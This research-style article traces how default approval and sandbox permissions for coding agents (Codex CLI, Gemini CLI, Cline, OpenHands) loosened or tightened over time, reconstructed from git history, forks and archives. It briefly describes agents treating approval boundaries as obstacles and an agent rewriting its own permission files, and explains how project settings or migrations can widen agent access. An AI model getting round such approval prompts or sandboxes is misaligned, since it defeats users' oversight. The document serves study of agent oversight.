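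Git cannot trace a setting through a rewrite in another language, because the new lines have no counterpart in the old program. When OpenAI rewrote Codex in Rust, for example, it replaced the setting `approvalMode` with `approval_policy`. Someone who traced `approval_policy` back to its first commit would have found the start of the Rust version, not the start of the default. A researcher has to treat the two programs as separate agents, establish each one's default, and use the releases to find out when users moved from one to the other.

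When a project splits its code over several repositories, as OpenHands has done, the developers may copy files without their history. In the new repository, every copied line then appears to date from the split. Git computes a file's identifier from its contents, so an unedited file has the same identifier in both repositories. Searching the old repository for that identifier with `git log --find-object` leads to the commit where the earlier history continues. If the developers edited the file while copying it, this search fails, and the next best option is to search for a distinctive line.

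### Software Heritage, mirrors and forks

Rewriting a repository's git history changes only that repository, so older copies elsewhere can expose the rewrite. Rapaport and colleagues describe how Software Heritage's crawlers periodically store a complete snapshot of each repository, so commits that later disappear from the repository remain in the earlier snapshot.

A researcher can check whether a main branch has been rewritten by taking the identifier of its latest commit from an old snapshot and looking for that commit in the current branch's history. If it is there, nobody has altered it or any commit before it since the snapshot, because its identifier depends on the whole chain of earlier commits. If it is missing, comparing the two versions shows what changed. Rapaport and colleagues built GitHistorian to automate such checks, but it needs a local database prepared from Software Heritage's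 data. Their database, like their study, stops at August 2024, so comparing snapshots by hand is easier for recent agents.

A mirror is useful only if it keeps what the original repository loses, and one that copies every change automatically will also copy a force-push. To preserve future changes, the researcher can keep a series of dated clones. *Continuously Mining Distributed Version Control Systems* (German, Adams and Hassan, 2016) used this method for the Linux kernel and the repositories that feed into it.

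A fork that its owner has stopped updating keeps the project's files as they were when the owner last copied them. Several old forks of Codex still contain earlier versions of OpenAI's README, and together they show how it described the default at different times.

| README preserved in a fork | Stated default | Clue to the date of the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's early TypeScript version | "Suggest": the agent may read files but must ask before edits and all other commands | Codex does not yet support organisations with Zero Data Retention, an option under which OpenAI does not store their data |
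| OpenAI's later TypeScript version | The same, now also listed as `approvalMode: suggest` | Codex supports these organisations |
| OpenAI's Rust version | `untrusted`, read-only | The setting names are `untrusted` and `sandbox.mode` |
| OpenAI's version with GPT-5 | `on-request`, with the recommended sandbox mode depending on version control | It mentions GPT-5 and refers to `codex-rs/config.md` |

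None of these texts is dated, and the date of a copy doesn't show when the text was accurate. An August 2026 copy of the early TypeScript README describes a default that OpenAI had replaced about a year earlier. Someone who dated the text by the copy would wrongly conclude that Codex had returned to asking about every edit.

The clues in the right-hand column give better dates. OpenAI introduced the name `untrusted` in June 2025 and replaced `sandbox.mode` in July, so the Rust README probably comes from the weeks between. The version that mentions GPT-5 probably dates from that model's release on 7 August 2025 or later. It also refers to the settings file by the location it had before OpenAI reorganised the documentation on 27 August, which narrows the range to about three weeks. Both estimates assume that OpenAI kept the README up to date with the code.

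A README may not match the code in the same commit. In the later TypeScript README, OpenAI stated that Codex had no sandbox by default on Linux, but the build instructions further down included a step to download "prebuilt sandboxing binaries" for Linux. Perhaps the Linux sandbox existed but was off by default, or perhaps someone had forgotten to update the earlier passage. A researcher would have to read the code from that commit to find out.

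The fork's own history usually gives a more exact answer. The researcher finds the last commit that changed the README and looks up its identifier in OpenAI's repository. A match proves that the text is OpenAI's, not the fork owner's, and shows where it falls in the sequence of commits on the main branch. If the owner has rebased the fork, the identifiers no longer match and the committer dates don't help. *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (2022) points out that rebasing a fork erases the evidence of when earlier patches arrived in it.

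### What open repositories leave out

A complete and correctly dated history still covers only the code that the vendor publishes. In the Codex repository, this is the client, which runs on the user's computer. OpenAI's README directs people who want the cloud-based agent to a separate website. The defaults of that service can change without a commit to the public repository, and so can remote settings that change a local agent's behaviour.

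The repository doesn't contain the model either, which matters for `on-request`, the approval policy that lets the model decide when to ask. If OpenAI replaces the model with one that asks less often, users will see fewer prompts under the same policy. Codex 0.15.0 introduced `on-request` and a new default model together, so a user who noticed a difference after updating could not tell from the settings alone which had caused it. Running the same tasks with the old and new models under one fixed client version would separate the effects, if both models were still available.

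Detailed histories exist mainly for agents with public code, which may not be typical of all agents. Vendors who develop in public might be more careful about loosening a default because outsiders can read the diff, or they might choose looser defaults because they expect more technical users. None of the studies above compares open and closed agents, so we have no measured correction for this selection bias.

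A partial check is to compare open and closed agents using evidence that exists for both, such as archived documentation from the same months. Anthropic loosened the default of Claude Code, which it does not develop as open source, by moving to auto mode in August 2026, a year after OpenAI loosened the default of Codex. Two cases are too few to establish a trend across the industry.

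## What does the record of Codex CLI show?

Codex CLI's default permissions loosened most in August 2025. Until then, the agent had to ask before it edited any file. Afterwards, it could edit files and run commands without asking in any folder the user had trusted. That default was still in place in August 2026. OpenAI had changed many other permissions by then, and several of those changes placed tighter limits on the agent.

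The table gives the changes in order, with each commit's date in its own time zone. A dash means the release still needs to be looked up with `git tag --contains`. "Blog only" marks an entry that should be checked against the repository before anyone relies on it.

| Code date | Release | Old default | New default | Kind of change | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | First version | None | `suggest` | Starting point | README copy |
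| 24 June 2025 (#1373) | – | TypeScript program: `suggest` | Rust program: asks unless a command is on the safe list, read-only sandbox | Different program, similar permissions | Commit, README copy |
| 24 June 2025 (#1378) | – | `unless-allow-listed` | `untrusted` | Renamed only | Commit |
| 1 August 2025 (#1765) | – | `.git` writable in `workspace-write` on macOS | `.git` read-only | Stricter | Commit |
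| 5 August 2025 (#1865) | 0.15.0 | `untrusted` | No change, but `on-request` available | New option | Commit, release note |
| 7 August 2025 (#1919) | – | `/tmp` outside `workspace-write` | `/tmp` included | Looser, same name | Commit |
| 7 August 2025 or later (#1929) | 0.15.0 | `untrusted`, read-only | `on-request`, with `workspace-write` in trusted folders | Looser | Diff, release note |
| Between #1929 and #3341 | – | Trust covers one exact folder | Trust extends to other working copies of the repository | Looser, same name | Two diffs |
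| 27 August 2025 (#2724) | None | Permissions described in the README | Described in the `docs` folder | Documentation only | Commit |
| 25 September 2025 or later (#3341) | – | Unattended runs in trusted folders: read-only | `workspace-write` | Looser | Diff, review comment |
| Between 25 September 2025 and April 2026 (#4941) | – | Declined folders: `on-request`, read-only | `untrusted`, `workspace-write` | Approval stricter, sandbox looser | Undated diff |
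| 19 October 2025 | None | Earlier wording | Read-only until the user trusts the folder, then "Auto" | Documentation only | Dated lines in the file |
| 18 November 2025 | None | "Auto" | "Agent" | Renamed only | Dated lines in the file |
| 15 December 2025 (#8088) | – | `.codex` writable inside writable folders | `.codex` read-only | Stricter | Commit title |
| 12 February 2026 | – | No change | `on-failure` deprecated | Option on its way out | Commit message |
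| By May 2026 | 0.122 (blog only) | The user reviews requests | No change, but auto-review available | New option | OpenAI documentation |
| By May 2026 (#20133) | 0.128.0 | No change | `--full-auto` deprecated | Shortcut on its way out | Blog only |
| By 7 August 2026 | 0.147.0 | Credentials usable in untrusted repositories | Use blocked | Stricter | Blog only |
| 20 August 2026 (#39630) | 0.149.0 | Untrusted folders: safe commands run without asking | Every command needs approval | Stricter | Pull request quoted in a blog |
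| By 26 August 2026 | 0.150.0 | Paths the sandbox cannot evaluate: allowed on Linux and Windows | Blocked | Stricter | Blog only |

### From three modes to two settings

OpenAI launched Codex CLI in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex*. The first version, written in TypeScript, had one control with three modes. In `suggest`, the default, the agent could read files but had to ask before editing anything or running other commands. A third-party tutorial, *Chapter 4*, explains that `auto-edit` removed the prompt for edits inside the project and kept the one for shell commands. `full-auto` removed both prompts.

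These names have lasted longer than the program. *Hedwig and the Case for Dynamic Autonomy*, by the blogger Daniel Vaughan (2026), still presented them as Codex's approval modes in July 2026, about a year after OpenAI moved to a different system.

The Rust version has separate settings for approval and the sandbox. On 24 June 2025, Michael Bolin of OpenAI gave it the three sandbox modes it still had in August 2026: `read-only`, `workspace-write` and `danger-full-access`. A user who passed no flags got `read-only`, and `--full-auto` selected `workspace-write`. Bolin noted that one function still mixed up sandbox and approval preferences.

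Later the same day, Bolin renamed the approval policy `unless-allow-listed` to `untrusted` without changing what it did, because he thought "trusted" described commands more accurately than "safe". In the same commit, he deleted the `AutoEdit` approval policy, which he said the developers were not really using. The Rust version therefore had no direct counterpart to the TypeScript version's middle mode.

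No commit changes `suggest` to `untrusted`, because the two settings belong to separate programs that OpenAI developed side by side for a time. On 27 June, Bolin wrote that the Rust version was close to its beta release. The default of Codex that summer therefore depended on which program a person had installed. The two defaults look similar, since both allowed reading and required approval for edits. To determine whether the change from `suggest` to `untrusted` loosened the default permissions, a researcher would have to compare which commands each program counted as read-only.

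### `on-request` and `/tmp`

An OpenAI developer added the `on-request` policy as an experiment on 5 August 2025, in #1865. The idea was to tell the model about the sandbox and let it decide when it needed to leave. The summary mentions some encouraging local tests but gives no measurements. The commit did not affect users who had not set a policy; they got `on-request` through #1929.

Bolin's #1919, which was merged into the main branch on 7 August, expanded what `workspace-write` allows. In June he had described the mode as allowing writes to the working folder and, on macOS, the user's temporary folder. After #1919 it also allowed writes to `/tmp`, where many Unix programs keep temporary files. A command run by the agent could now alter another program's files there without a prompt, if the operating system's ordinary file permissions allowed it.

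A user can exclude the folder with the setting `exclude_slash_tmp`. The commit's summary gives the value for doing so as `false`, which is probably a mistake, because the setting's name implies `true`.

Users who had already chosen `workspace-write` got access to `/tmp` with the first release that contained #1919. New users still had `read-only` as their default, so they got access only when #1929 made `workspace-write` the default in trusted folders.

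OpenAI has also narrowed what the same mode allows. *Agent IDE* (2025), a fork of Codex that displays OpenAI's commits, lists a change from 15 December 2025 that makes a `.codex` folder read-only when it is inside a writable folder. According to OpenAI's documentation, a project's `.codex` folder can contain its own configuration, hooks and rules for Codex. An agent that could write there might have changed its own permissions for a later session.

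### The fallback by trust state

*Onboarding flow with persistence (#1929)* introduced folder trust. A user's answer applied only to the exact folder, because the function that checked for trust looked up only the current path in the settings file. By the time OpenAI replaced that function in #3341, it also looked up the root folder of the git repository, so trusting the main copy of a repository also covered its worktrees (additional working copies). The two diffs show only that this change happened between #1929 and #3341, but running `git log -L` on the old function, starting from the commit before #3341, would find it.

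Pull request #3341 itself loosened the default for unattended runs, which use the command `codex exec`. Folder trust had previously affected only the interactive program. During the review, Bolin asked about `codex exec`, and the pull request's developer, dylan-hurd-oai (2025), replied, "If you trust the directory, we can give exec more permissions." He moved the trust check into code shared by both forms of the program. `codex exec` always sets the approval policy to `never`, so it does not prompt for approval. In a trusted folder with no sandbox setting, it could previously only read files, but after the change it could also edit them. OpenAI's summary of #3341 does not mention this change either.

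A later change dealt with people who declined to trust a folder. They had selected "No, ask me to approve edits and commands", but according to *Handle "Don't Trust" directory selection in onboarding (#4941)*, Codex blocked all their writes instead of asking. Judging by the code of #1929, the agent should have requested permission to leave the read-only sandbox, but the bug reports behind #4941 suggest that it often did not. This is a good reason to run an old version as well as read its code.

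The fix had two parts:

- Codex now saved the refusal as `trust_level = "untrusted"`, so the trust screen no longer returned at every start.
- In such a folder it used the approval policy `untrusted` with the sandbox mode `workspace-write`.

The change made the approval policy stricter, since commands outside the safe list now needed a person's consent. It also loosened the sandbox, where approved commands could now write to the project. On Windows, the expected sandbox mode in OpenAI's tests is `read-only`, because Codex downgraded `workspace-write` there.

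The mirror's page for #4941 shows no date, but the change builds on #3341, whose developer was still revising it on 25 September 2025. *Permissions, Trust, and File-Edit Approvals* quotes the resulting code in a copy from April 2026. A full clone would narrow this interval of about seven months to a single day.

These changes made the last step of both fallback chains depend on trust state. The table shows the result on macOS and Linux for an interactive session when neither control is set.

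| Trust state | After #1929 | After #4941 | After #39630 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted | `on-request`, `workspace-write` | No change | No change |
| User declined | `on-request`, read-only | `untrusted`, `workspace-write` | Approval for every command unless a rule allows it |
| No answer saved | `on-request`, read-only | No change | No known change |

Users who have set one of the two controls don't see the trust screen. If they have no saved answer to it, the other control comes from the last row. According to *How do permissions work in Codex?*, the fallback for these users was still `on-request` in June 2026.

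### Documentation changes without a change in permissions

The history of the repository's documentation doesn't match that of its code. On 27 August 2025, OpenAI reorganised the documentation and removed the README's separate recommendations for version-controlled and other folders, which can still be read in the diff of *README / docs refactor (#2724)*. The commit changed documentation and images, so the removal is not evidence of a new default.

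The wording from 19 October is more misleading. In *Sandbox & approvals* (2025), OpenAI stated that until the user trusts a workspace, "every edit or command requires approval". According to the August README, Codex could run read-only commands without approval. In the code, #3341 kept the fallback from #1929, which let the model run commands in the read-only sandbox without asking. Someone comparing only the two documents would therefore wrongly record a stricter default in October. OpenAI may just have shortened the explanation.

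On 18 November, OpenAI renamed the preset for trusted folders from "Auto" to "Agent" in the main text of *Sandbox & approvals*, but left the old name in a table further down the page. The described permissions stayed the same.

Both dates come from a line-by-line view like `git blame`, so a researcher has to open the commits to see what the surviving sentences replaced.

### Auto-review and the end of `--full-auto`

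Auto-review lets a second agent answer approval requests in place of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the steps. The main agent works inside its sandbox and requests approval before acting outside it. The reviewer reads a short transcript and the exact request, then approves or denies it. After a denial, the main agent has to find a safer way or ask the user. Codex stops the turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews.

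The separate reviewer is supposed to have less reason than the main agent to approve actions without scrutiny. The main agent's job is to finish the task, and OpenAI argues on its alignment blog that this creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle.

Auto-review doesn't widen the sandbox or open the network, and it doesn't change the default, because the user has to turn it on. OpenAI's own configuration, published in *Running Codex safely*, has an explicit line that enables it. If OpenAI made auto-review the default, that would count as a loosening.

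The version that introduced auto-review is less certain. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026) dates it to 0.122. His *Codex CLI Smart Approvals* (2026) describes a wider system, "enabled by default since v0.120", in which Codex proposes rules based on past approvals. In that account too, the reviewer agent works only when the user has configured it. Taking "enabled by default" to include auto-review would add a large loosening of permissions to the history that probably never happened.

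In the October 2025 documentation, OpenAI listed `--full-auto` as equivalent to `workspace-write` with `on-request`, which was also the default for trusted folders. The flag had therefore become unnecessary in interactive use for anyone who trusted the folder. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that #20133 deprecated the flag in version 0.128.0, and that the flag already had no effect in the interactive program. Sources differ on when OpenAI removed it from `codex exec`.

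Vaughan counts the removal as part of a "hardening" of permissions. The removal may prevent accidents in old scripts, but it doesn't make the default stricter. In April 2025, the name had belonged to the most autonomous mode. It was going out of use partly because the Rust version of that mode now matched the default in a trusted folder.

### The retirement of `untrusted`

On 20 August 2026, OpenAI removed the approval policy `untrusted` in pull request #39630 and released the change in version 0.149.0 the same day. The most detailed account is Crosley's blog post *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (2026), which quotes two of the three points in the pull request's description. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.149.0-alpha.4* (2026) independently supports this account by comparing successive builds. In a test version from that morning, the flag `--ask-for-approval` no longer offered `untrusted`,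 leaving only `on-request` and `never`.

Of the named policies, `untrusted` required a person's approval most often. The effect of retiring it depended on how a user had come to have it, so the change was not necessarily the major loosening it appears to be.

Nothing changed for new users who trusted the folder. Their default was already `on-request` with `workspace-write`, and it had not included `untrusted` for a year.

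Pull request #39630 made the default stricter for users who had declined to trust a folder. Before the change, Codex could run commands from a list of known safe ones in such a folder without asking, such as listing files. The pull request deleted that list. According to the description Crosley quotes, Codex now requests approval for every command in an untrusted folder unless an explicit rule allows it.

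A user who had written `approval_policy = "untrusted"` in the settings could not start a session. Crosley tested version 0.149.1 with an empty settings folder and got an error message with an instruction to remove the setting. He recommends replacing it with `on-request`. This is looser in a writable workspace, because commands inside the sandbox no longer cause a prompt. The loss is greater for someone who had combined `untrusted` with `danger-full-access`, because there is no sandbox boundary to trigger the ordinary approval requests.

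Users can restore some of the old approval prompts by writing rules for particular commands, such as one that requires approval for every `git push`. But they now have to think of each risky command in advance, whereas Codex used to ask for approval for everything except a list of safe commands.

The settings no longer include `approval_policy = "untrusted"`, which described how to treat commands, but they still include `trust_level = "untrusted"`, which describes a folder. Until #39630, an untrusted folder got the `untrusted` approval policy when the user had set no policy. A search for `untrusted` will therefore keep finding matches after August 2026, and someone could wrongly conclude that the policy had survived.

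Documentation can mislead in the same direction. Crosley found `untrusted` still in OpenAI's online examples on 25 August, five days after the release.

OpenAI may have reduced the number of policies for reasons that have little to do with autonomy. It deprecated `on-failure` in February 2026 because, according to the commit message preserved in *Agent IDE* (2026), the policy performed worse than `on-request` and the team wanted fewer, better-working sandbox configurations. The same motive would explain why it retired `untrusted`, though the quoted parts of #39630 don't give a reason.

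Version 0.149.0 also changed how Codex resumes old sessions. Previously, Codex could silently apply the current defaults. According to the release notes Crosley quotes, it now restores the session's previous permissions. A default from an earlier version may therefore stay in effect in old sessions after an update. Crosley did not test a session that had been using `untrusted`.

### Is there a steady drift towards autonomy?

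Two other entries from August 2026 point towards stricter permissions, but both depend on blog posts. Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) describes a block on using credentials in untrusted repositories. His later post reports that 0.150.0 stopped the Linux and Windows sandboxes from allowing access to paths they could not evaluate. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.150.0* (2026) confirms that this version came out on 26 August, but that doesn't confirm the sandbox change.

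Vaughan's technical details need checking. In the same post, he recommends running `codex exec` with the `--ask-for-approval` flag, but Crosley found that `codex exec` rejects it. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.151.0-alpha.4* (2026) records that OpenAI was already testing 0.151.0 by 27 August, so the table needs the diffs of later versions before anyone uses it to describe the autumn of 2026.

The table has five looser changes and six stricter ones, counting the two halves of #4941 separately. All five looser changes had entered the code by April 2026, probably most of them by the end of 2025. Three of the six stricter ones are from August 2026. The changes do not look like a steady drift. For an ordinary user who trusts the folder, the approval policy and sandbox mode changed together once, in August 2025, and then stayed the same for a year. The network setting didn't loosen. Commands in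 the default sandbox had no network access in June 2025, and OpenAI still described this as the default in May 2026.

However, the count gives every change the same weight, even though #1929 let the agent edit a whole project without asking and the change to `.codex` protected one folder. Codex did become much more autonomous by default between April 2025 and August 2026, but it would be a mistake to assume that its autonomy rose steadily between those dates and will keep rising at the same rate.

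The count probably also misses more loosenings than tightenings. Developers tended to describe protections in commit titles, as they did when they made `.git` and `.codex` read-only. But the looser defaults in #1929 and #3341 were part of commits about onboarding and a settings bug, and the wider reach of folder trust was found only by comparing two versions of a function. Someone who searched only the titles would have concluded that Codex became steadily safer.

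## What do Gemini CLI, Cline and OpenHands show?

In Codex, the most important change appeared in the code as a new default value. Defaults are harder to trace in Gemini CLI, Cline and OpenHands, because an agent can gain or lose freedom while the declared value stays the same. Gemini CLI's approval setting has the value `default`, whose meaning depends on separate rules for each tool. Cline saves its settings on the user's machine, so a new default may reach only new installations. The developers of OpenHands rewrote the agent, renamed the approval setting and moved it to another repository. The documented default now depends on how someone runs the agent.

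Several of these changes have no exact date yet. A dash in the tables marks information that still has to come from a full clone of the repository.

### Gemini CLI's approval modes

The `general.defaultApprovalMode` setting controls Gemini CLI's approval policy. Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* lists three values for it: `default` prompts for approval, `auto_edit` approves file edits automatically, and `plan` limits the agent to reading. Another mode, YOLO ("you only live once"), approves every action. Users can't select it in a settings file, so they have to start the program with `--yolo` or `--approval-mode=yolo`.

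The declared default is the value `default`. The repository has a generated settings schema, `schemas/settings.schema.json`, so a researcher can follow a single file. Markers in the documentation's source suggest that a program also generates the list of settings there. This may explain why Google's documentation contradicted itself about folder trust. The list probably comes from the code, and someone probably wrote the trusted folders page by hand. If so, the list is the better evidence of the declared default.

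Google gives the order in which Gemini CLI applies its settings, from weakest to strongest:

1. Defaults in the code
2. A system-wide file of defaults
3. The user's settings file
4. The project's settings file
5. A system-wide file of overrides
6. Environment variables
7. Command-line options

The project's settings, in `.gemini/settings.json` in the project folder, override the user's. Without other safeguards, a downloaded repository could therefore select `auto_edit` for a user who had chosen to see every prompt. When folder trust is on, Gemini CLI limits this risk by prompting before every tool in an untrusted folder. Users can turn on YOLO mode only from the command line, so no file in a repository can turn it on. Google may have made this rule to limit the same risk, although the setting's description gives no reason. Because project settings override user settings, anyone testing an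 old version needs an empty project folder as well as an empty user folder.

Command-line options also override the settings an organisation controls. Google provides a setting, `security.disableYoloMode`, which is off by default and blocks YOLO mode even when the user passes the flag.

| Date | Version | Change | Kind of change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| – | – | #6024 adds `--approval-mode` | New option |
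| 1 September 2025 | 0.4.0 | Google deprecates several command-line options in favour of settings | No known change in permissions |
| 15 September 2025 | 0.6.0 | Switching to auto-edit or YOLO by keyboard also approves prompts already on the screen | Looser, same name |
| – | – | Runs with nobody at the keyboard stop trusting folders automatically | Stricter |
| By summer 2026 | – | `general.defaultApprovalMode` exists, with `default` as its default | New setting |
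| By summer 2026 | – | Plan mode is available | New option |

The two exact dates come from Google's *Gemini CLI Changelog* (2025). Its entries for versions 0.4.0 to 0.7.0 do not mention `--approval-mode`, but this is weak evidence about when the option arrived, because each entry ends with a line about many smaller changes that Google did not list. The commit for #6024 will be better evidence.

The setting `general.plan.enabled` is true by default, but this only makes plan mode available. A new session still starts in `default` mode.

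The September 2025 change did not affect the default, because the user had to press a key to leave it, but it did change what that keypress did. Before version 0.6.0, someone who switched to YOLO while a prompt was on the screen still had to answer it. From that version on, the keypress also approved the action in the prompt.

In September 2025, users could switch a running session to YOLO with a keyboard shortcut, but Google later stated that YOLO "can only be enabled via command line". Either that rule covers only the mode in which a session starts, or Google has since removed the shortcut. The keyboard-handling code would show which explanation is correct.

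Gemini CLI's declared default was to prompt for approval in both September 2025 and the summer of 2026. Codex's default loosened, and by the summer of 2026 Codex had for a year been editing files in trusted folders without asking. But the Gemini CLI evidence comes from only two points in time, and the comparison depends on what "prompts for approval" covers.

### What `default` means in Gemini CLI

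In Gemini CLI, the policy engine's rules determine which actions cause a prompt when the approval mode is `default`. If Google changed the rule for one tool from "ask" to "allow", the agent could do more without asking, but the approval mode would still be `default`, and a search for `defaultApprovalMode` would not reveal the change.

A reader can't tell from the word `default` whether the browser agent will ask for confirmation before a sensitive action, such as filling in a form or running a script on a page. According to Google, the setting that requires manual confirmation for these actions is off by default, but other rules may still cause a prompt.

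Users' earlier answers can also become part of the policy. With `security.enablePermanentToolApproval` on, the confirmation prompt offers to allow a tool in all future sessions. A second setting, `security.autoAddToPolicyByDefault`, preselects that answer for low-risk tools in trusted folders. Both are off by default. If Google turned both on, people who press Enter without reading would gradually give the agent permanent permissions, and again the approval mode would not change. The highlighted answer on Codex's trust screen similarly determined what many new users got.

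To trace the meaning of `default`, a researcher has to list the tools in an old version and a later one, and find the rule that applies to each tool. The researcher can check the results by running both versions, requesting the same actions in each, and noting which ones cause an approval prompt. These actions might include reading a file, editing one, running a harmless command and fetching a web page. This check catches rule changes that nobody thought to search for, but only those that affect the actions tested.

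### Gemini CLI's sandbox

A new user of Gemini CLI gets permission prompts but probably no sandbox. Google treats sandboxing as optional. Gemini CLI can sandbox the whole program or isolate individual tools, and the setting that isolates tools, `security.toolSandboxing`, is off by default.

The setting `tools.sandboxNetworkAccess` is also off. It controls whether the sandbox may use the network, so without a sandbox, commands have the same network access as the user. Someone compiling a table of agents could mistakenly enter "network off" for both Codex and Gemini CLI, although only Codex's commands would be blocked from the network by default.

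YOLO removes the prompts, so it matters a great deal whether it also turns on the sandbox. Google's list of settings does not mention a link between the two. If there is one, it is probably in the code that reads the command-line options, so it would not show up in the defaults for approval or sandboxing.

A researcher can test this easily by starting the version in question with `--yolo` and reading the footer, which displays the sandbox status unless the user has hidden it. In versions with the keyboard shortcut, it is also worth switching to YOLO during an ordinary session. A sandbox around the whole program normally has to be in place at startup, so the same mode could offer less protection when someone turns it on later.

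A project can also customize its sandbox through its `.gemini` folder, using either a macOS sandbox profile or instructions for building a container. The sandbox may therefore impose different limits in two projects that use the same version of Gemini CLI.

### Cline's auto-approve settings

Cline is an extension for the code editor VS Code. Cline's *Auto Approve & YOLO Mode* describes separate settings for different kinds of action rather than a single approval mode. The program checks these settings each time the agent is about to act.

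| Kind of action | Base setting | Wider setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | Files in the project | Files anywhere |
| Editing | Files in the project | Files anywhere |
| Running commands | Commands marked as safe | Commands marked as needing approval |
| Using the browser | All browser actions | None |
| Using MCP servers (external tools connected to the agent) | All their tools | None |

Cline's wider settings work only when the base setting is on. If a user's saved settings allow edits anywhere but the base setting for edits is off, Cline still requires approval. A researcher who reads only one field can therefore get the effective permission wrong.

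Cline limits access to files outside the project through its approval policy, not a sandbox. When the setting for reading outside the project is off, Cline asks the user for permission before it reads there. Commands have their own settings, so this limit may not cover them. One of Cline's examples of a command commonly treated as safe is `cat package.json`, which prints a file. If the model also marks a `cat` command for a file in the user's home folder as safe, the agent could probably read that file without a prompt, even with the setting off.

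The model, rather than a fixed list, classifies commands as safe or risky by setting a flag, `requires_approval`, on each command it proposes. It commonly marks `npm install` as requiring approval, because that command changes the project's dependencies, and `npm test` as not requiring it. But `npm test` runs whatever script the project defines under that name, which may do far more than test the code. The same settings can also produce different approval prompts with a different model, as with `on-request` in Codex.

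Part of Cline's default is therefore in the instructions that tell the model when to set the `requires_approval` flag. A search for the flag's name finds edits to lines that contain it, but can miss a rewritten sentence next to them. Running `git log -L` on the whole block of instructions is safer.

Cline also recommends "a good default setup", in which the agent may read project files and must ask about everything else. This advice to users may not match the values that a new installation starts with, which can be established only from the code.

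### Cline's new controls and YOLO mode

| Order | Change | Kind of change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 3.12 | Users can stop automatic reading and editing outside the project | New option, perhaps stricter by default |
| – | Separate settings for each kind of action replace a master switch | Depends on each user's saved settings |
| Before the CLI | YOLO mode | New option |
| After YOLO mode | A command-line version of Cline | New product surface |

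Cline announced with version 3.12 that users could "now disable" automatic reading and editing of files outside the project. Before this version, turning on automatic reading presumably turned it on for the whole computer. Cline announced support for xAI's Grok 3 Mini in the same post, so the version cannot be older than that model. The tag for 3.12 in the repository will give a closer date.

The default became stricter only if the new controls were initially set to restrict access. In that case, Cline began asking users about files that it had previously read without asking. Otherwise, nothing changed for users who left the controls alone. The announcement described access outside the project as something to turn off, but the later documentation describes it as something to turn on. Cline may have reversed the default, or someone may only have rewritten the explanation.

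Cline's YOLO mode approves everything, including file changes anywhere on the system and the switch from planning to acting. In an early description, Cline said the mode was "built primarily for our upcoming scriptable CLI". The mode therefore existed in the extension before the command-line version came out, but the description doesn't date either one.

Cline's users turn the mode on with a checkbox, and no warning appears. The mode then applies until they untick the box, whereas Gemini CLI's users have to select YOLO again each time they start the program. Full approval is not the declared default in either program, but someone who ticked Cline's box for one experiment may still be running it that way months later. A history of defaults can't show how many people are doing so.

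The defaults of Cline's command-line version have to be traced separately. Cline designed that version's YOLO mode for fully autonomous runs, but this does not prove that such runs start in YOLO mode. A researcher would have to check what the command-line version does when the user passes no option, and whether it reads the extension's saved settings.

### Saved settings and migrations

Once a program has saved a user's settings, a new default in the code may have no effect for that user. For example, if a hypothetical agent called Quill changed its default for file edits from "ask" to "allow" in version 2, it might still ask users whose settings it had saved in version 1.

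| User | What Quill had saved before the update | File edits in version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Installs Quill for the first time | Nothing | Allowed |
| Never opened the settings, and Quill saves only what users change | Nothing | Allowed |
| Never opened the settings, and Quill saves every setting at the first start | "Ask" | Quill still asks |
| Turned on notifications, and Quill saves all its settings together | "Ask" | Quill still asks |

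The person who turned on notifications never chose a setting for file edits. Quill saved the old default along with the notification setting, and the program can no longer distinguish that default from a deliberate choice. The same could easily happen in Cline if it saves all its auto-approve settings as one object, because notifications are one of those settings.

Version 2 changes the default for new users, but some existing users keep the old value for as long as they keep the program, so the rollout may never be complete. A researcher investigating an incident needs to know when the user first installed the agent as well as which version was running.

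Developers can get around this with migration code, which runs after an update and rewrites the saved settings to fit the new version. It can apply a new default to existing users, keep their old permissions, or change the permissions by accident. Cline's removal of a master switch is an example. In older versions, the switch turned all automatic approval on or off, and the separate settings mattered only when it was on. A user could have turned the switch off and left "edit files" ticked.

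| Saved before the update | If the new version ignores the old switch | If a migration takes the old switch into account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch on, edits ticked | Edits without asking | Edits without asking |
| Switch off, edits ticked | Edits without asking | Asks first |
| Switch off, edits not ticked | Asks first | Asks first |

In the second row, the agent could edit files without permission even for a user who had turned automatic approval off. No default value would have changed, and a fresh installation would behave normally. To find out whether this happened to Cline's users, one would have to read the migration code from the release that removed the switch.

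To find out who was affected, a researcher can take these steps:

1. Find the name under which the program saves the settings.
2. Find every piece of code that reads this name, including code that fills in missing fields.
3. Check whether a migration rewrites the settings first, and whether it runs once or at every start.
4. Install the last version before the change, save several combinations of settings, update, and note what the agent does.

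The fourth step starts with saved settings, unlike the usual test, which starts with an empty settings folder and can only show what new users get. It takes more work because the researcher has to run the old version to create those settings. A file written by hand may lack fields that the old version would have included.

### OpenHands before the rewrite

OpenHands has two generations, V0 and V1. In V0, an on-off setting, `confirmation_mode`, controlled whether the agent asked for approval before acting. OpenHands' *Configuration Options* gives the default as false, so the agent did not ask. The setting for a component that rates how risky an action is, `security_analyzer`, was empty by default. Both settings are in the V0 class `SecurityConfig`, which is where `git log -L` should start.

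OpenHands V0's sandbox mode was much stricter than its approval policy. Its `runtime` setting, which determines where the agent runs commands, defaulted to `docker`, so commands ran in a container largely separate from the rest of the computer. By default, OpenHands V0 did not ask for approval but confined the agent to a container, while Gemini CLI asks but probably runs commands directly on the user's machine, so the number of prompts alone is not enough to rank the two.

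An older version of OpenHands' *Configuration Options*, kept under the project's former All Hands name, has the same approval default but gives `runtime` as `eventstream`. The difference is more likely a change of name than the introduction of a container, because both versions specify the same container image (the template from which Docker creates a container). V0 was therefore probably using containers already, and it would probably be a mistake to record the later value as a new, stricter default.

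The older text also lists a default model with the date 22 October 2024 in its name, so the text can't be earlier than that. The model name doesn't set a latest possible date for the text, because the later V0 text lists the same model.

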